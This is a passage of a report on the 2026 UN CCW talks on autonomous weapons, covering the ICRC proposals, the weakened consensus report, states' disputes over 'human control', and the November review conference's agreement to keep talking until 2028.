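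By July the draft also asked for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported that text as a basis for a treaty and proposed two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show the danger of allowing other targets, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time but has returned to civilian use when the weapon strikes. Under these rules no officer could send a drone to hunt for fighters in their homes, but a drone could still attack the launcher beside the house, so a bypass of the casualty limit would remain possible.

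The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report kept a definition, the need for human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final text dropped references to design and development, ethics, traceability and explainability. Traceability was the draft's most direct basis for requiring a record of who raised a limit in a bypass and what happened next.

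States also disagree about what the surviving words require. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey said that the terms control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law and do not mean constant direct control. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. On that reading, a colonel's two-hour bypass could count as human control, though a state that expects a person to assess each attack would disagree.

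The dispute continued at a preparatory meeting the following week. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that states should choose their own forms of control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

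The review conference was due to run from November 16 to 20 (Reaching Critical Will, *Seventh CCW Review Conference*) but finished a day late (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

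Delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. Advocacy groups blamed Russia most for the result. The agreement does not change existing law, so a state that fields a weapon with a bypass has no new treaty duty to record who used the bypass.
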